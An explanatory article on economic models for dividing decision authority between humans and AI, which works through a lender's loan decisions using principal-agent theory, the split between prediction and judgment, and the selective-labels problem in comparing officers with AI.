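# Dividing decision authority between humans and AI: the economic models and how to use them

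## What is being allocated when a person or an AI gets the final say

An organisation that uses AI in its decisions must settle whether a person or the AI has the final say, or whether each decides different cases. Economists have modelled this problem since about 2017, starting from an older theory of how firms divide authority between superiors and subordinates. Most of that theory also applies to AI.

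Lenders face this problem now. Humans made the loan decisions for most of the history of consumer credit, but AI agents are moving deeper into the mortgage process, according to PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026). Suppose a small manufacturer asks a lender for $200,000 to buy a machine. The lender can refuse, lend the full sum, lend less against collateral, or spread the repayments over more years. A loan officer has visited the workshop and met the owner, while an AI has read the accounts and compared them with those of thousands of earlier borrowers.

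The lender is the principal, meaning the person or organisation that allocates the decision and bears its results. The loan officer is the human agent, who decides on the lender's behalf. His aims may differ from the lender's, perhaps because he earns a bonus based on loan volume or dislikes refusing a client he will meet again. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. It arises when the agent knows things about the case that the principal does not and wants something slightly different, and the principal cannot easily check what he did.

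### Formal and real authority

Suppose the lender's credit policy names the officer as the signer. An outsider who reads it still does not know who determines which loans go out. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, gave economists terms for this difference. Formal authority is the recognised right to make the final decision. Real authority is effective control over the choice, whoever holds the formal right. In their example, shareholders have limited control over a board of directors, which top executives may dominate, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

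The gap between having the right to decide and actually controlling the decision comes from differences in information. A superior can always overrule her subordinate, but she will let his decision stand if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants.

The same thing can happen when the subordinate is a machine. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Banks are already close to this situation. They let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). If the loan officer reads only the memo, the AI's draft probably determines whether the loan is approved.

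### Why giving control away can pay

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal and an agent choose one of several projects, or none. At the lender, the projects are different ways to structure the loan, and choosing none means refusing it. The principal is a credit manager whose aims are exactly the lender's, and the agent is the loan officer who reports to her. At first neither can tell the structures apart, and some are bad enough that picking one blindly would be worse than refusing the loan.

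The lender gets B from the superior's favourite structure but only αB from the officer's. The officer gets b from the officer's own favourite and βb from the superior's. The shares α and β, which lie between 0 and 1, measure congruence, or how well the two sides' aims agree. Each side then works to find out what the structures are worth. The officer learns everything with probability e and the superior with probability E, and a side that doesn't learn everything learns nothing. Raising either probability takes effort, and each further increase takes more. Whoever lacks formal authority reports to the other, who chooses the structure.

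The lender's expected payoff, before subtracting the cost of the superior's effort, is

- EB + (1 − E)eαB if the superior keeps formal authority;
- eαB + (1 − e)EB if the officer receives it.

In the first expression, the superior gets her preferred option whenever she is informed. When she has learned nothing and the officer has learned something, she accepts his proposal because αB is more than she would get by refusing. He then has real authority but not formal authority. In the second expression, he gets his preferred option whenever he is informed and takes her suggestion only when he has learned nothing.

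Authority also changes how hard each side works. When the superior has control, the officer's knowledge affects the decision only if she has learned nothing herself, so a small increase in his chance of learning is worth (1 − E)b to him. When he has control, it is worth (1 − βE)b, which is at least as much because β is at most 1. He therefore works harder, and she works less because she can no longer overrule him.

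This example uses invented figures to show the size of the trade-off. B is $10,000, and α and β are both 0.75. The superior's effort costs $8,000 × E², and the officer's effort costs him 0.625b × e². When each side chooses its best effort given the other's, the results are as follows.

| | Superior decides | Officer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the superior learns (E) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Chance that the officer learns (e) | 0.48 | 0.68 |
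| Expected return on the loan | $6,160 | $5,740 |
| Cost of the superior's effort | $1,280 | $320 |
| Net payoff to the lender | $4,880 | $5,420 |

Giving the officer control costs the lender $420 in worse-chosen loans but saves $960 of the superior's time. If the officer is less trustworthy, with α at 0.4 and everything else unchanged, the lender does better when the superior decides, netting about $3,760 instead of $3,040.

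Two assumptions matter a good deal for a lender. The first is that the officer's favourite loan always leaves the lender with some profit. Loans can lose money, and Aghion and Tirole note that where a proposal might do so, an uninformed superior can still use her formal right by withholding approval until the officer shows her evidence that rules out the bad project. The second is that nobody knows in advance which choice is right. Where both sides know what counts as misconduct, such as embezzling or cheating on taxes, closer checking makes the agent behave better. A lender has both kinds of problem, because it wants officers to look hard for good loans and also not to falsify the file.

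Liberti (2003), in *Initiative, Incentives and Soft Information*, tested which effect was stronger inside a bank. In September 2000, a foreign-owned bank in Argentina made some of its corporate account managers "senior bankers", who no longer reported to a unit head but kept the same pay scheme. Liberti compared them with managers in a unit that the bank left alone, using surveys in which client firms rated their account managers. Clients reported more effort from the newly independent managers, and the bank received fewer complaints. These managers also relied more on soft information, the kind that a superior cannot easily verify, when they priced loans. The sample was small (26 managers in 1999 and 24 in 2001), the bank did not pick the senior bankers at random, and clients' perceptions may not match actual effort. Liberti checked whether selection explained the result and concluded that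 it did not.

Evidence from China is consistent with this. Many banks there gave individual loan officers more authority in 2002 and 2003. Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015), in *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, found that the banks' internal risk ratings predicted loan outcomes better afterwards. Neither study involved an AI, but both support the claim that a loan officer's effort depends on how much his findings count, and the later models of AI rely on that claim.

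In a laboratory game reported in *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013), many subordinates put in too little effort, and principals often kept authority even when giving it up would have earned them more. A manager's reluctance to delegate a decision is therefore weak evidence that she should keep it.

### Where an AI can stand

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) applies this model to AI by having a machine do the superior's search. The machine has probability E of learning what the options are worth, and its search adds no cost per case, so the comparison no longer includes the cost of the superior's time. A lender can choose among roughly five arrangements, some with such a machine and some without.

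| Arrangement | Who holds formal authority | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | The officer | He decides from the accounts and a visit, with no score |
| Human advised by AI | The officer | The AI ranks the applications and he approves or refuses |
| AI with human fallback | The AI | The AI picks the loan terms when it can identify the best ones; otherwise the officer's proposal goes through |
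| AI alone | The AI | It approves and refuses small loans that no officer sees |
| Cases split | The AI on some cases, the officer on others | The AI handles renewals under $20,000 and officers take the rest |

A human fallback is easy to confuse with a split of cases. Under a split, a rule assigns each case in advance to the AI or the officer. With a fallback, the AI has the right to decide every case, and the officer has to be ready for any of them without knowing which ones he will be needed for. This makes him less willing to prepare than he would be under a split.

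Aghion and Tirole describe a variation they call contingent delegation, which fits several of these rows. The agent acts without prior approval, and the principal can stop him afterwards, but at a cost, so she does it only when a lot is at stake. A lender could let its AI approve loans this way and keep a short period in which staff can cancel a loan before the money is sent.

None of the rows shows how much of the work the AI does. PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026) reports that First Internet Bank of Indiana used AI agents to cut its compliance review of small-business loan applications from between eight and ten hours to under one. A saving like that is possible under any arrangement except the human alone. People also seem to distinguish the amount of work from the authority to decide. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026)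 judged separately how much work an AI should carry out and where authority over consequential decisions should stay.

The choice among the arrangements depends on four quantities. The first is accuracy, meaning how often the officer and the AI each get the answer right. The second is the difference in aims, captured by α and β, which determines how much an answer that is right for the officer is worth to the lender. The third is effort, which determines whether the officer has an answer at all. The fourth is how people use advice. In the 1997 model, the superior accepts or overrules a proposal exactly when she should, but a real loan officer may ignore a good score or follow a bad one. A lender that has tested only its AI's accuracy has not measured the officer's accuracy or any of the other three quantities. *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* (Cao, 2026) makes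 the similar point that capability is only part of the decision, and that bankers must also establish the limits of delegation, the consequence of errors and who can intervene.

### From scores to agents

AI has changed since economists wrote most of these models. Athey and colleagues (2020) had in mind partly self-driving cars with a human override, suggested scripts for customer service, and scores for risk or priority in hiring, audits, sentencing and fraud detection. Miller (2020), explaining their work for Stanford's business school, gave the example of a system that ranks loan applications and leaves the lending decision to staff.

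The evaluation group METR times people on a large set of tasks and uses those times to estimate how long a task AI models can complete. In February 2026 the best model it had measured succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people 14 and a half hours, compared with four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that the abilities AI research draws on were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Progress is less even than these figures imply. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that everyday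 work is messier than benchmarks, though even on his figures AI systems do far more than produce a score. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, estimates built on METR's measure are 33 times longer than the tasks in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than those in Google's.

The newer systems suit the theory better in one respect. The AI in Athey and colleagues' model learns what every option is worth, whereas a credit score only estimated the chance of default on a loan that somebody else had designed. An agent that collects the documents, drafts several loan structures and recommends one comes closer to what the model assumes.

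The models fit less well in other respects. They describe a single decision made at one moment, but an agent makes many small choices on the way to its recommendation, such as which figures to leave out of the memo. The officer's formal authority covers only the signature at the end. It is also less clear than it was whose aims the AI serves. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) anticipates agents that act for other people, firms or agents, with objectives the delegator does not know.

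Aghion and Tirole showed that a firm does best to give each superior more subordinates than she can properly check, because people she cannot check show more initiative. An AI agent does not work harder because its supervisor is busy, so a manager who oversees too many agents loses control without gaining any initiative. *Intelligent AI Delegation* raises the question of how many agents one expert can reliably oversee, which is therefore more pressing than the old theory would suggest.

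Someone allocating a decision, or checking an existing allocation, can take the questions in this order. The first step is to separate prediction from judgment and measure whether the human or the AI decides better. In a loan decision, prediction is estimating whether the borrower will default, and judgment is working out how bad a default would be. The next questions are how authority affects the human's effort, how much the human's other aims worsen the decisions, and how reliable the AI should be. The steps after that are to test how people use the AI's advice, decide which cases to allocate separately, and check that whoever signs off is really deciding. The last questions are how fast authority should move, how to maintain human skill, and whether judgment will stay with people once AI learns their preferences.

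## Separating prediction from judgment

When a customer pays by card, the bank has to approve or refuse the payment without knowing whether it is fraudulent. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) uses this decision to separate prediction from judgment. Prediction means using available information to estimate an unknown fact, in this case whether the payment is fraudulent. Judgment means working out how good or bad each action would be in each possible situation. If the bank knew whether the payment was fraudulent, it would know whether to refuse it. When the bank is unsure, it also needs to know how much it would lose by approving a fraudulent payment and how much by refusing an honest customer, who may switch to another card for good.

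Economists normally assume that the decision maker already knows these payoffs, so that better information helps her only by telling her more about the facts. Agrawal and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, finding out the payoffs takes time, and only a person can do it. (Whether AI can learn to do it is a separate question, and so is the value of what Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, call opportunity judgment, the ability to recognise a chance to start or improve something.)

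A loan decision shows how prediction and judgment combine. Suppose that refusing a sound borrower costs the lender $10,000 in lost profit and lending to a borrower who defaults costs $90,000. The lender should then refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 10%, because 10,000 / (10,000 + 90,000) = 0.1. If a manager decides that a sound borrower is worth $30,000, counting profit from later loans, the limit rises to 25%. The lender now accepts an applicant with a 15% chance of default, whom it would have refused before, although the prediction has not changed.

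### Taking a decision apart

*A Simple Tool to Start Making Decisions with the Help of AI* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) provides a form with seven headings, called the AI Canvas, that managers can use to separate prediction from judgment in their own decisions. Its example is a security company that has to respond to home alarms, over 97% of which are false. The table shows this example beside the loan to the small manufacturer.

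| Heading | Home alarm | Loan to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Did an unknown person set off the alarm? | Will the firm default? |
| Judgment | What a wasted call-out costs, and what an ignored intruder costs | What a lost client costs, and what a default costs |
| Action | Send a guard, phone the owner or do nothing | Refuse, lend in full, lend less against collateral or spread the repayments |
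| Outcome | Whether the response was the right one | Whether the loan made money |
| Input data | Movement and images at the time of the alarm | The firm's accounts and application |
| Training data | Past alarms and their causes | Past loans and how they ended |
| Feedback data | Results of alarms since the system went live | Repayments on loans made since then |

Prediction in this sense includes estimating what is already true, as well as forecasting the future. The alarm system does this, and so does an AI that reads a set of accounts to work out who really owns the firm.

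The hardest part of filling in the form is sorting the loan officer's contributions into evidence and judgment. Most of what he learns on a visit is evidence for a prediction, though people often call all of it judgment. If he sees that half the machines are idle, he should raise his estimate of the chance of default. This is private information because he can observe it and the AI cannot, but the lender could in principle type it into the AI. If he thinks the lender should accept a thin margin because the firm employs half the town, he is exercising judgment. A useful test is whether a remark changes how likely an outcome is or how much the outcome matters.

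The outcome row is also easy to misread. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a person can be right to trust his own view over the model's and still appear wrong afterwards, because chance affects the result. One bad loan is therefore weak evidence about the officer's prediction or his judgment.

### A model with two states

Agrawal and colleagues use a small model to work out what each input is worth. In one possible version for the lender, the manufacturer is equally likely to repay early or late. The lender can make a smaller loan against collateral, which earns a safe payoff S either way, or lend the full sum, which earns either a high payoff R or a low payoff r.

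Nobody has yet worked out which of these the full loan would earn in either state. A firm that repays early pays less interest but may come back for a bigger loan, while one that repays late pays more interest but may take up a lot of staff time. In each state, the full loan earns R with probability v, independently of what it earns in the other state.

Suppose R is $10,000, r is $0, S is $6,000 and v is 0.5. The full loan is worth $5,000 on average, so a lender that knows nothing more makes the safe loan. It also makes the safe loan if it knows that the full loan pays in one state and not in the other, but doesn't know which state will occur, because the full loan is still worth $5,000 on average. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the safe choice is better in both cases, so that prediction has something to add.

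| What the lender has | Expected payoff | With these figures |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input | S | 6 |
| Prediction alone | S | 6 |
| Costless judgment alone | v²R + (1 − v²)S | 7 |
| Prediction and costless judgment | vR + (1 − v)S | 8 |

Prediction alone is worth nothing. Even if the AI establishes that the firm will repay late, the lender doesn't know whether a full loan to a late payer is good business, so the full loan is still worth 5 and the lender still makes the safe one. With judgment alone, the lender knows how the full loan would turn out in each state but not which state it is in. It makes the full loan only if that would turn out well in both states, which happens a quarter of the time. With both prediction and judgment, it makes the full loan whenever that would turn out well in the state the AI has identified, which happens half the time.

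Prediction alone has zero value in the model because the model assumes that neither state favours the risky action until someone has thought about it. This assumption does not fit every decision. In the card example, everyone knows which action suits which state, so a perfect prediction would be enough to decide without any judgment. An estimate of default is an intermediate case. It is useful by itself because everyone knows that a default is bad, but it is never certain, so the lender still has to know how bad a default would be. The model fits best where people would remain unsure what to do even if they had all the facts.

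### When judgment takes time

Thinking about payoffs delays the decision. In the model, an officer who considers one state for one period works out its payoff with probability λ, and if he fails he can try again in the next period. Each period of delay reduces the value of the final payoff to a fraction δ of what it was. On average, the share of the payoff that survives is

λ̂ = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ).

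If a loan officer has a 50% chance of reaching a view each week, and the lender loses 10% of a loan's value for every week it waits, the efficiency of judgment, λ̂, is about 0.91.

If the AI has predicted the state, the officer needs to think only about that state, and the lender's expected payoff is 8λ̂. If λ̂ is at least 0.75, this is at least as good as making the safe loan immediately.

Without a prediction, the officer has to think about states that may never occur. Proposition 1 in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* shows that he should never commit in advance to judging both states, and that he should stop if the safe loan is better in the first state he judges, because nothing he could learn about the other state would change the decision. That leaves two sensible plans.

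- He judges one state and acts on the result. If the full loan pays there, it is worth 7.5, the average of a certain 10 in that state and an unexamined 5 in the other. The plan as a whole is worth 6.75λ̂, which beats the safe loan once λ̂ passes about 0.889.
- He judges one state and, if the full loan pays there, goes on to judge the other. This is worth 4λ̂² + 3λ̂, which beats the shorter plan once λ̂ passes 0.9375.

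The next table shows how much a prediction adds as the officer gets better at judging.

| Efficiency of judgment (λ̂) | Best payoff without prediction | Payoff with prediction | Gain from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6.00 (safe loan at once) | 6.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 6.00 (safe loan at once) | 6.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.92 | 6.21 (judges one state) | 7.36 | 1.15 |
| 0.9375 | 6.33 (either plan) | 7.50 | 1.17 |
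| 0.96 | 6.57 (may judge both) | 7.68 | 1.11 |
| 1.00 | 7.00 (may judge both) | 8.00 | 1.00 |

Two inputs are complements if more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. To find out which applies here, Agrawal and colleagues suppose that the AI delivers a prediction a fraction p of the time. The lender's expected payoff is then p times the payoff with prediction plus (1 − p) times the payoff without it. Under Proposition 2, p and λ̂ are complements as long as λ̂ is below the level at which the officer would be willing to judge both states without a prediction. Above that level, which is 0.9375 with these figures, they are substitutes.

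The reason is how often the officer uses his skill. Below 0.9375, he judges at most one state when he has no prediction, and faster thinking helps him more when the AI has told him which state matters. Above 0.9375, he may judge two states in a row when he has no prediction, so faster thinking can help him twice, compared with once when he has a prediction.

In the proposition, prediction and judgment become substitutes when judgment is very easy. When judgment is very hard, with λ̂ below 0.75 in this example, the officer doesn't bother to judge at all and a prediction is worth nothing to him. The two are complements between these limits. The abstract by Agrawal and colleagues mentions only the lower limit, saying more loosely that they are complements "as long as judgment is not too difficult". A reader could take this to mean, incorrectly, that they become substitutes when judgment is hard.

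For a lender, the lower limit probably matters more. Even when the officer is perfectly efficient, a prediction is worth only slightly less, 1.00 instead of 1.17. But when the officer's efficiency is between 0.75 and 0.889, it is worth paying the officer to think about a case only if the AI has made a prediction. A lender that installs a prediction system may therefore have more use for human judgment than before.

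An organization that uses AI for prediction may not want the judgment to come from the same people as before. Agrawal and colleagues ask whether a radiologist, trained to interpret scans, is still the best person to decide whether a biopsy is worthwhile once a machine reads the scan, or whether someone later in the process should decide. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022), in *From prediction to transformation*, expect decision rights to move to wherever judgment is still needed. At the lender, the officer holds authority partly because he was the one who could tell good borrowers from bad. If the AI does that better, the case for his authority rests on his private information and on whether he knows what a default or a lost client would cost the lender, which the credit manager may know better.

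### Good news and bad news

Better prediction does not raise the value of every kind of judgment. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb change the model so that the decision maker roughly knows the payoffs from the start. The risky action earns R in a good state and r in a bad one, each with probability one half, and the safe action again earns S. But a case may also have a hidden opportunity, which would raise the risky action's payoff in the good state by Δ, or a hidden cost, which would lower that payoff by Δ. The two are equally likely and never occur together.

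In this example, R stays at 10, r at 0 and S at 6, and Δ is 6. One application in five has a hidden opportunity, such as a large contract the manufacturer is about to win, and one in five has a hidden cost, such as a dispute with the manufacturer's landlord.

Without a prediction, the lender makes the safe loan. If the officer discovers a hidden opportunity, the full loan becomes worth 8, the average of 16 and 0. The lender then switches to the full loan and gains 2. If he discovers a hidden cost, nothing changes, because the lender was not going to make the full loan. An officer who always finds opportunities therefore adds $400 per application on average, and one who always finds costs adds nothing.

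Now suppose the AI always predicts the state correctly. When the state is good, the lender makes the full loan, and learning about an opportunity doesn't change that. If the lender learns about a cost, it switches to the safe loan, which earns 6, because the full loan would then earn only 4. Since the state is good half the time, an officer who always finds costs adds $200 per application, and one who always finds opportunities adds nothing.

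This result is Proposition 1 of the 2018 paper. Better prediction substitutes for judgment about hidden opportunities and complements judgment about hidden costs, because information is valuable only if it can change the decision. A decision maker who knows little plays safe, so only discovering a hidden opportunity can change her choice. A good prediction leads her to take more risks, and when she does, only discovering a hidden cost can change it. For an officer who is equally good at finding both, prediction and judgment are complements only if S − r is more than twice R − S, meaning the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. With the figures above, S − r is 6 and twice R − S is 8, so the AI reduces the total value of his judgment from $400 to $200. If the safe loan earned 7, prediction and judgment would be complements.

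As a lender's AI improves, its loan officers should spend less time building a case for promising applicants and more time looking for reasons to decline applicants the AI rates highly. This assumes that the lender declines applicants when it knows little about them. If it normally lends unless it finds a reason not to, its officers should already be looking for such reasons.

The relative importance of accurate and frequent predictions depends on the type of judgment. Agrawal and colleagues conclude in the 2019 chapter that better judgment makes accuracy more important relative to frequency. In the 2018 paper, they find something close to the opposite for people who are good at spotting hidden costs. If Δ is at least as large as R − r, these people are better off with a system that makes predictions more often but is right less often, because they can catch some of the bad risks themselves.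 Neither result gives a lender a general rule for choosing between more accurate and more frequent predictions.

### Which cases to program, judge or leave to a default

Real applications have many possible states, some common and some so rare that the AI cannot tell them apart. Agrawal and colleagues order the states from most to least frequent and suggest that they fall into three bands.

Some cases, such as a renewal for a client who has always paid on time, come up so often that people have already worked out the best action. The lender can program that action, and the AI only has to recognise the case. The AI can also recognise cases of middling frequency, such as a profitable bakery that wants to open a second shop in another city, but nobody has thought them through in advance, so a person has to apply judgment when they arise. In the rarest cases, the AI cannot identify the situation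 precisely, and the chapter assumes that thinking through every possibility would take more effort than it is worth. The best option is then a safe default, which a machine can also apply.

With the payoffs of the two-state model, a case is worth 8 in the first band, 8λ̂ in the second and 6 in the third. Suppose λ̂ is 0.9 and the bands hold 60%, 25% and 15% of applications. The average application is worth 0.60 × 8 + 0.25 × 7.2 + 0.15 × 6 = 7.5, or $7,500. If the AI learns to recognise a third of the cases it previously could not identify, 5% of all applications move from the default to the officers. The officers now judge 30% of cases, and the average rises to $7,560. Later the lender may study their decisions and program the ones that keep recurring. If that moves 10% of applications from the officers to the machine, the average rises to $7,640 and the officers are left with 20%. So progress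 in AI can first increase the amount of human judgment, and the records of the officers' decisions can then allow the lender to automate it.

This account goes against the common view, which Agrawal and colleagues find in the work of the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo, that people will keep the most complex tasks. A complex case may be one where nobody knows how to improve on the default, and applying a default takes no skill. (The same authors' model of limited attention also ends with machines in effective control of some cases that people could have decided better.)

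Agrawal and colleagues present the three bands as speculation, and a lender can rely on them only if two conditions hold. First, there must be a default that does little harm. A lender can offer a small secured loan, but a hospital emergency department may have no similar option. Second, people must be unable to do better than the default. A loan officer with private information may find a case clear even when the AI cannot identify it, so the lender should compare the officer's results with those of the default before taking such cases away from him.

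### Goals that are hard to measure

In *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, the economist Andrea Prat (2019) agrees with the 2019 chapter that assuming organisations know their payoffs is unrealistic, and gives the example of university admissions. An AI trained on past students can predict an applicant's grades fairly well. But the university wants graduates who will add to its reputation and finances over decades, and it doesn't know how closely grades are related to that. Prat concludes that better prediction should make university leaders ask harder questions about their goals, which they can't answer with data on past grades.

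A lender has the same difficulty. It wants profit over its whole relationship with a client, but its AI might predict default within two years because its records contain many such defaults. Prat connects this with an older result about incentives, that a simple, measurable target makes people work hard, possibly at the wrong thing. A broad target is closer to what the organisation wants, but it is harder to tell whether anyone has met it, and a manager with a broad target may see less reason to adopt a new prediction system. Prat suggests that as prediction gets cheaper, organisations should lean towards rewarding judgment. A bonus for a low default rate, for example, pays the lender's officers mostly for something the AI now does. To reward their judgment, the lender would have to rely more on a manager's opinion of how well they weighed the risks, which is easier for an officer to dispute.

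Prat also notes that people respond to the system that assesses them. Consultants study what admissions offices look for and coach applicants accordingly, and fraudsters adapt to fraud detection. If loan brokers learn that an AI gives cash in the bank a lot of weight, more applicants will borrow from relatives the week before they apply, and the lender's old data will no longer describe its new applicants. The lender has no data on how people would behave under a rule it hasn't yet adopted, so it has to reason about their likely response. Because the choice of rule then affects the facts the AI predicts, the lender can't settle the prediction first and turn to judgment afterwards.

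### Decisions that do not divide cleanly

Prat's last point is one of several reasons to doubt that real decisions split into prediction and judgment. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb themselves describe human decision making as a routine that combines the two, so a person may be unable to say afterwards which one led to a decision. *Man and machine* (2026), which examines AI in judicial decisions, observes that judges may weigh more than the predicted outcome, and that a defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness may influence them. An outsider who sees a judge set a high bail can't tell whether she thought the defendant dangerous, disliked taking risks or was tired.

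Judgment can also determine which prediction is available. In the home-alarm example, cameras in every room would best recognise an intruder, but many owners would accept more false alarms to keep their privacy. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, raise a deeper objection, arguing that human reasoning from theories differs from AI's prediction from data. If the manufacturer wants to make a product nobody has ever sold, data on past loans are of little use in predicting how it will do, and a loan officer who believes in the product is relying on a theory of why customers would want it. Finally, a lender's action can change the state being predicted. A firm that would default on large monthly payments might manage smaller ones.

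Some of these difficulties have practical answers. If the terms of a loan affect the chance of default, the lender can ask for a separate prediction for each set of terms. If privacy limits the data, managers can settle that limit first and then build the best system it allows. An officer's theory about a new product is harder to separate from his judgment, but he can write down how likely he thinks success is before he says how much the lender should want it. This makes it easier to notice if his hopes for the firm have raised his estimate.

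There is also some evidence that separation improves the AI's performance. Engineers often build judgment into a system during training by penalising the more harmful type of error more heavily. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on chest X-rays in *Misaligned by Design*. They trained one set of neural networks to treat pneumonia as 99 times as important as any other finding, and trained another set without that weight, applying it to the predictions afterwards. The second set had a lower average loss (0.749 against 0.805), even on the weighted measure that the first set was trained on. On a standard set of small images, with the extra weight on cats, applying the weight afterwards reduced the loss by 27%.

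Autor and colleagues explain this by noting that a network is trained both to tell cases apart and to choose what to report. A heavy penalty for missing pneumonia pushes the network toward reporting a high probability for nearly every image, and then learning the differences between images does little to improve its training score. Final classifications improved less, by about 6% for pneumonia and not at all for two of the other conditions, an enlarged heart and infiltration of the lungs.

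Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a theoretical reason to expect the same in other fields. He proves that if building preferences into training makes fine distinctions less rewarding to learn, then under some further technical conditions a user does at least as well with a system trained only to estimate probabilities, whatever the user's goals turn out to be. A user can always apply new preferences to good probabilities but can't recover a distinction the system never learned. For the lender, this is a reason to train the AI on whether borrowers default and to keep the $10,000 and the $90,000 out of training, so that a manager can revise those figures without retraining it.

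The proof has limits that matter for dividing authority. It covers only outcomes with two possible values, such as default or repayment. It doesn't automatically extend to a user who has other information about the case, such as a loan officer who has visited the workshop. It also assumes that the user applies the right cut-off without effort. Gans shows that when people find detailed probabilities hard to work with, building the preferences in can still be better. An officer who sees "15%" and has to remember whether the limit for this type of loan is 10% or 25% may do worse than one who sees "refuse".

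Developers train the language models behind today's AI agents on people's ratings of their answers, which Gans treats as another way of building preferences into a system. This training improves the answers when the ratings reflect what the user wants, but makes the model less adaptable to users who want something else. A loan memo from such an agent may therefore contain judgments about caution or fairness that nobody at the lender has made. The lender can ask the agent to state the chance of default under each set of loan terms before it recommends one, and have the credit manager supply the costs.

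## Measuring whether the human or the AI decides better

A lender that wants to know whether its officers or its AI choose better borrowers will usually run the AI on past applications and compare the default rate among firms the AI would have approved with the rate among those its officers did approve. This can give a badly wrong answer, mostly because the lender never learns how the applicants it refused would have done. The officers may also have known things that aren't in the files, and the lender may care about more than defaults.

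### What the loan records leave out

Suppose 1,000 firms applied last year and the officers approved 600 of them. The AI would also have approved 600, including 500 of the same firms. Of those 500, 25 defaulted. Of the 100 that only the officers approved, 30 defaulted. The 100 firms that only the AI would have approved never received a loan, so nobody knows how many would have defaulted.

If an analyst scores each side on the loans with known outcomes, the AI's choices have a default rate of 5% (25 of 500) and the officers' choices 9.2% (55 of 600). But the AI's 500 loans had approval from both sides, while the officers' 600 needed only the officers' approval. The analyst should instead compare the two disputed groups of 100, and the AI is better only if fewer than 30 of the firms in its group would have defaulted. The table shows how much money depends on that number if, as before, a sound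 loan earns $10,000 and a default costs $90,000.

| Defaults among the AI's other 100 firms | AI's overall default rate | Lender's gain from using the AI instead of the officers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | $3 million |
| 10 | 5.8% | $2 million |
| 30 | 9.2% | $0 |
| 60 | 14.2% | −$3 million |
| 100 | 20.8% | −$7 million |

The lender's records are consistent with every row. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which outcomes (or "labels") anyone sees. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* gives lending and hiring as examples. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a similar problem has long been known in medicine as verification bias, which arises because doctors order the definitive test for only some patients.

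The AI can also choose better than the officers and still choose loans that aren't worth making. With these costs, the lender should refuse any group in which more than 10% will default. If 20 of the AI's 100 firms would have defaulted, the AI is better than the officers, but the lender would do better still by refusing both groups.

Similar firms that did get loans can fill the gap only if the officers' refusals had nothing to do with risks missing from the files. Suppose approved firms with the same AI risk estimates defaulted 12% of the time. Under that assumption, the AI's 100 firms would have produced about 12 defaults, and the AI would easily beat the officers. But if an officer refused a firm because he saw idle machines, that firm was probably a worse risk than an approved firm with identical accounts. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*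 (2026) reports only a range of possible results when the human may have seen more than the algorithm, and gets a single figure by assuming the human did not.

A credit manager can still calculate how wrong the assumption would have to be for the officers to match the AI. The refused firms would need to be 2.5 times as risky as approved firms with the same estimates (30 defaults instead of 12). If she finds that hard to believe, she has a reasonable case for the AI.

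She could also collect more evidence. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological patients whose treatment hid whether they would have recovered. Experts guess the missing outcomes, and the evaluation keeps those cases separate from cases with known outcomes. A panel of loan officers could similarly guess whether refused firms would have repaid, though it might repeat the original officers' mistakes.

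Lending to a random sample of the disputed firms gives firmer evidence. If the lender lends to 50 of the AI's 100 firms and 8 default, it estimates a default rate of 16%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 29%. The result favours the AI, but the lender has lost $300,000 on the 50 loans.

### Comparing lenient and strict decision makers

A lender can sometimes avoid that cost if its officers differ in strictness and receive similar applications. Suppose it assigns applications at random, and out of every 100, a lenient officer approves 80 and a strict officer 60. The lenient officer's 80 loans produce 12 defaults and the strict officer's 60 produce 7. The analyst has the AI reject the 20 loans it rates riskiest among the lenient officer's 80. If 8 of those 20 defaulted, the remaining 60 include 4 defaults, compared with the strict officer's 7. The analyst knows the outcome of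 every loan in this comparison.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses differences of this kind among judges in New York City, who decide whether defendants await trial at home or in jail. Within a given courtroom and shift, the assignment of cases to judges is close to random. The researchers trained an algorithm on the records of released defendants and compared its choices with the judges'. In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

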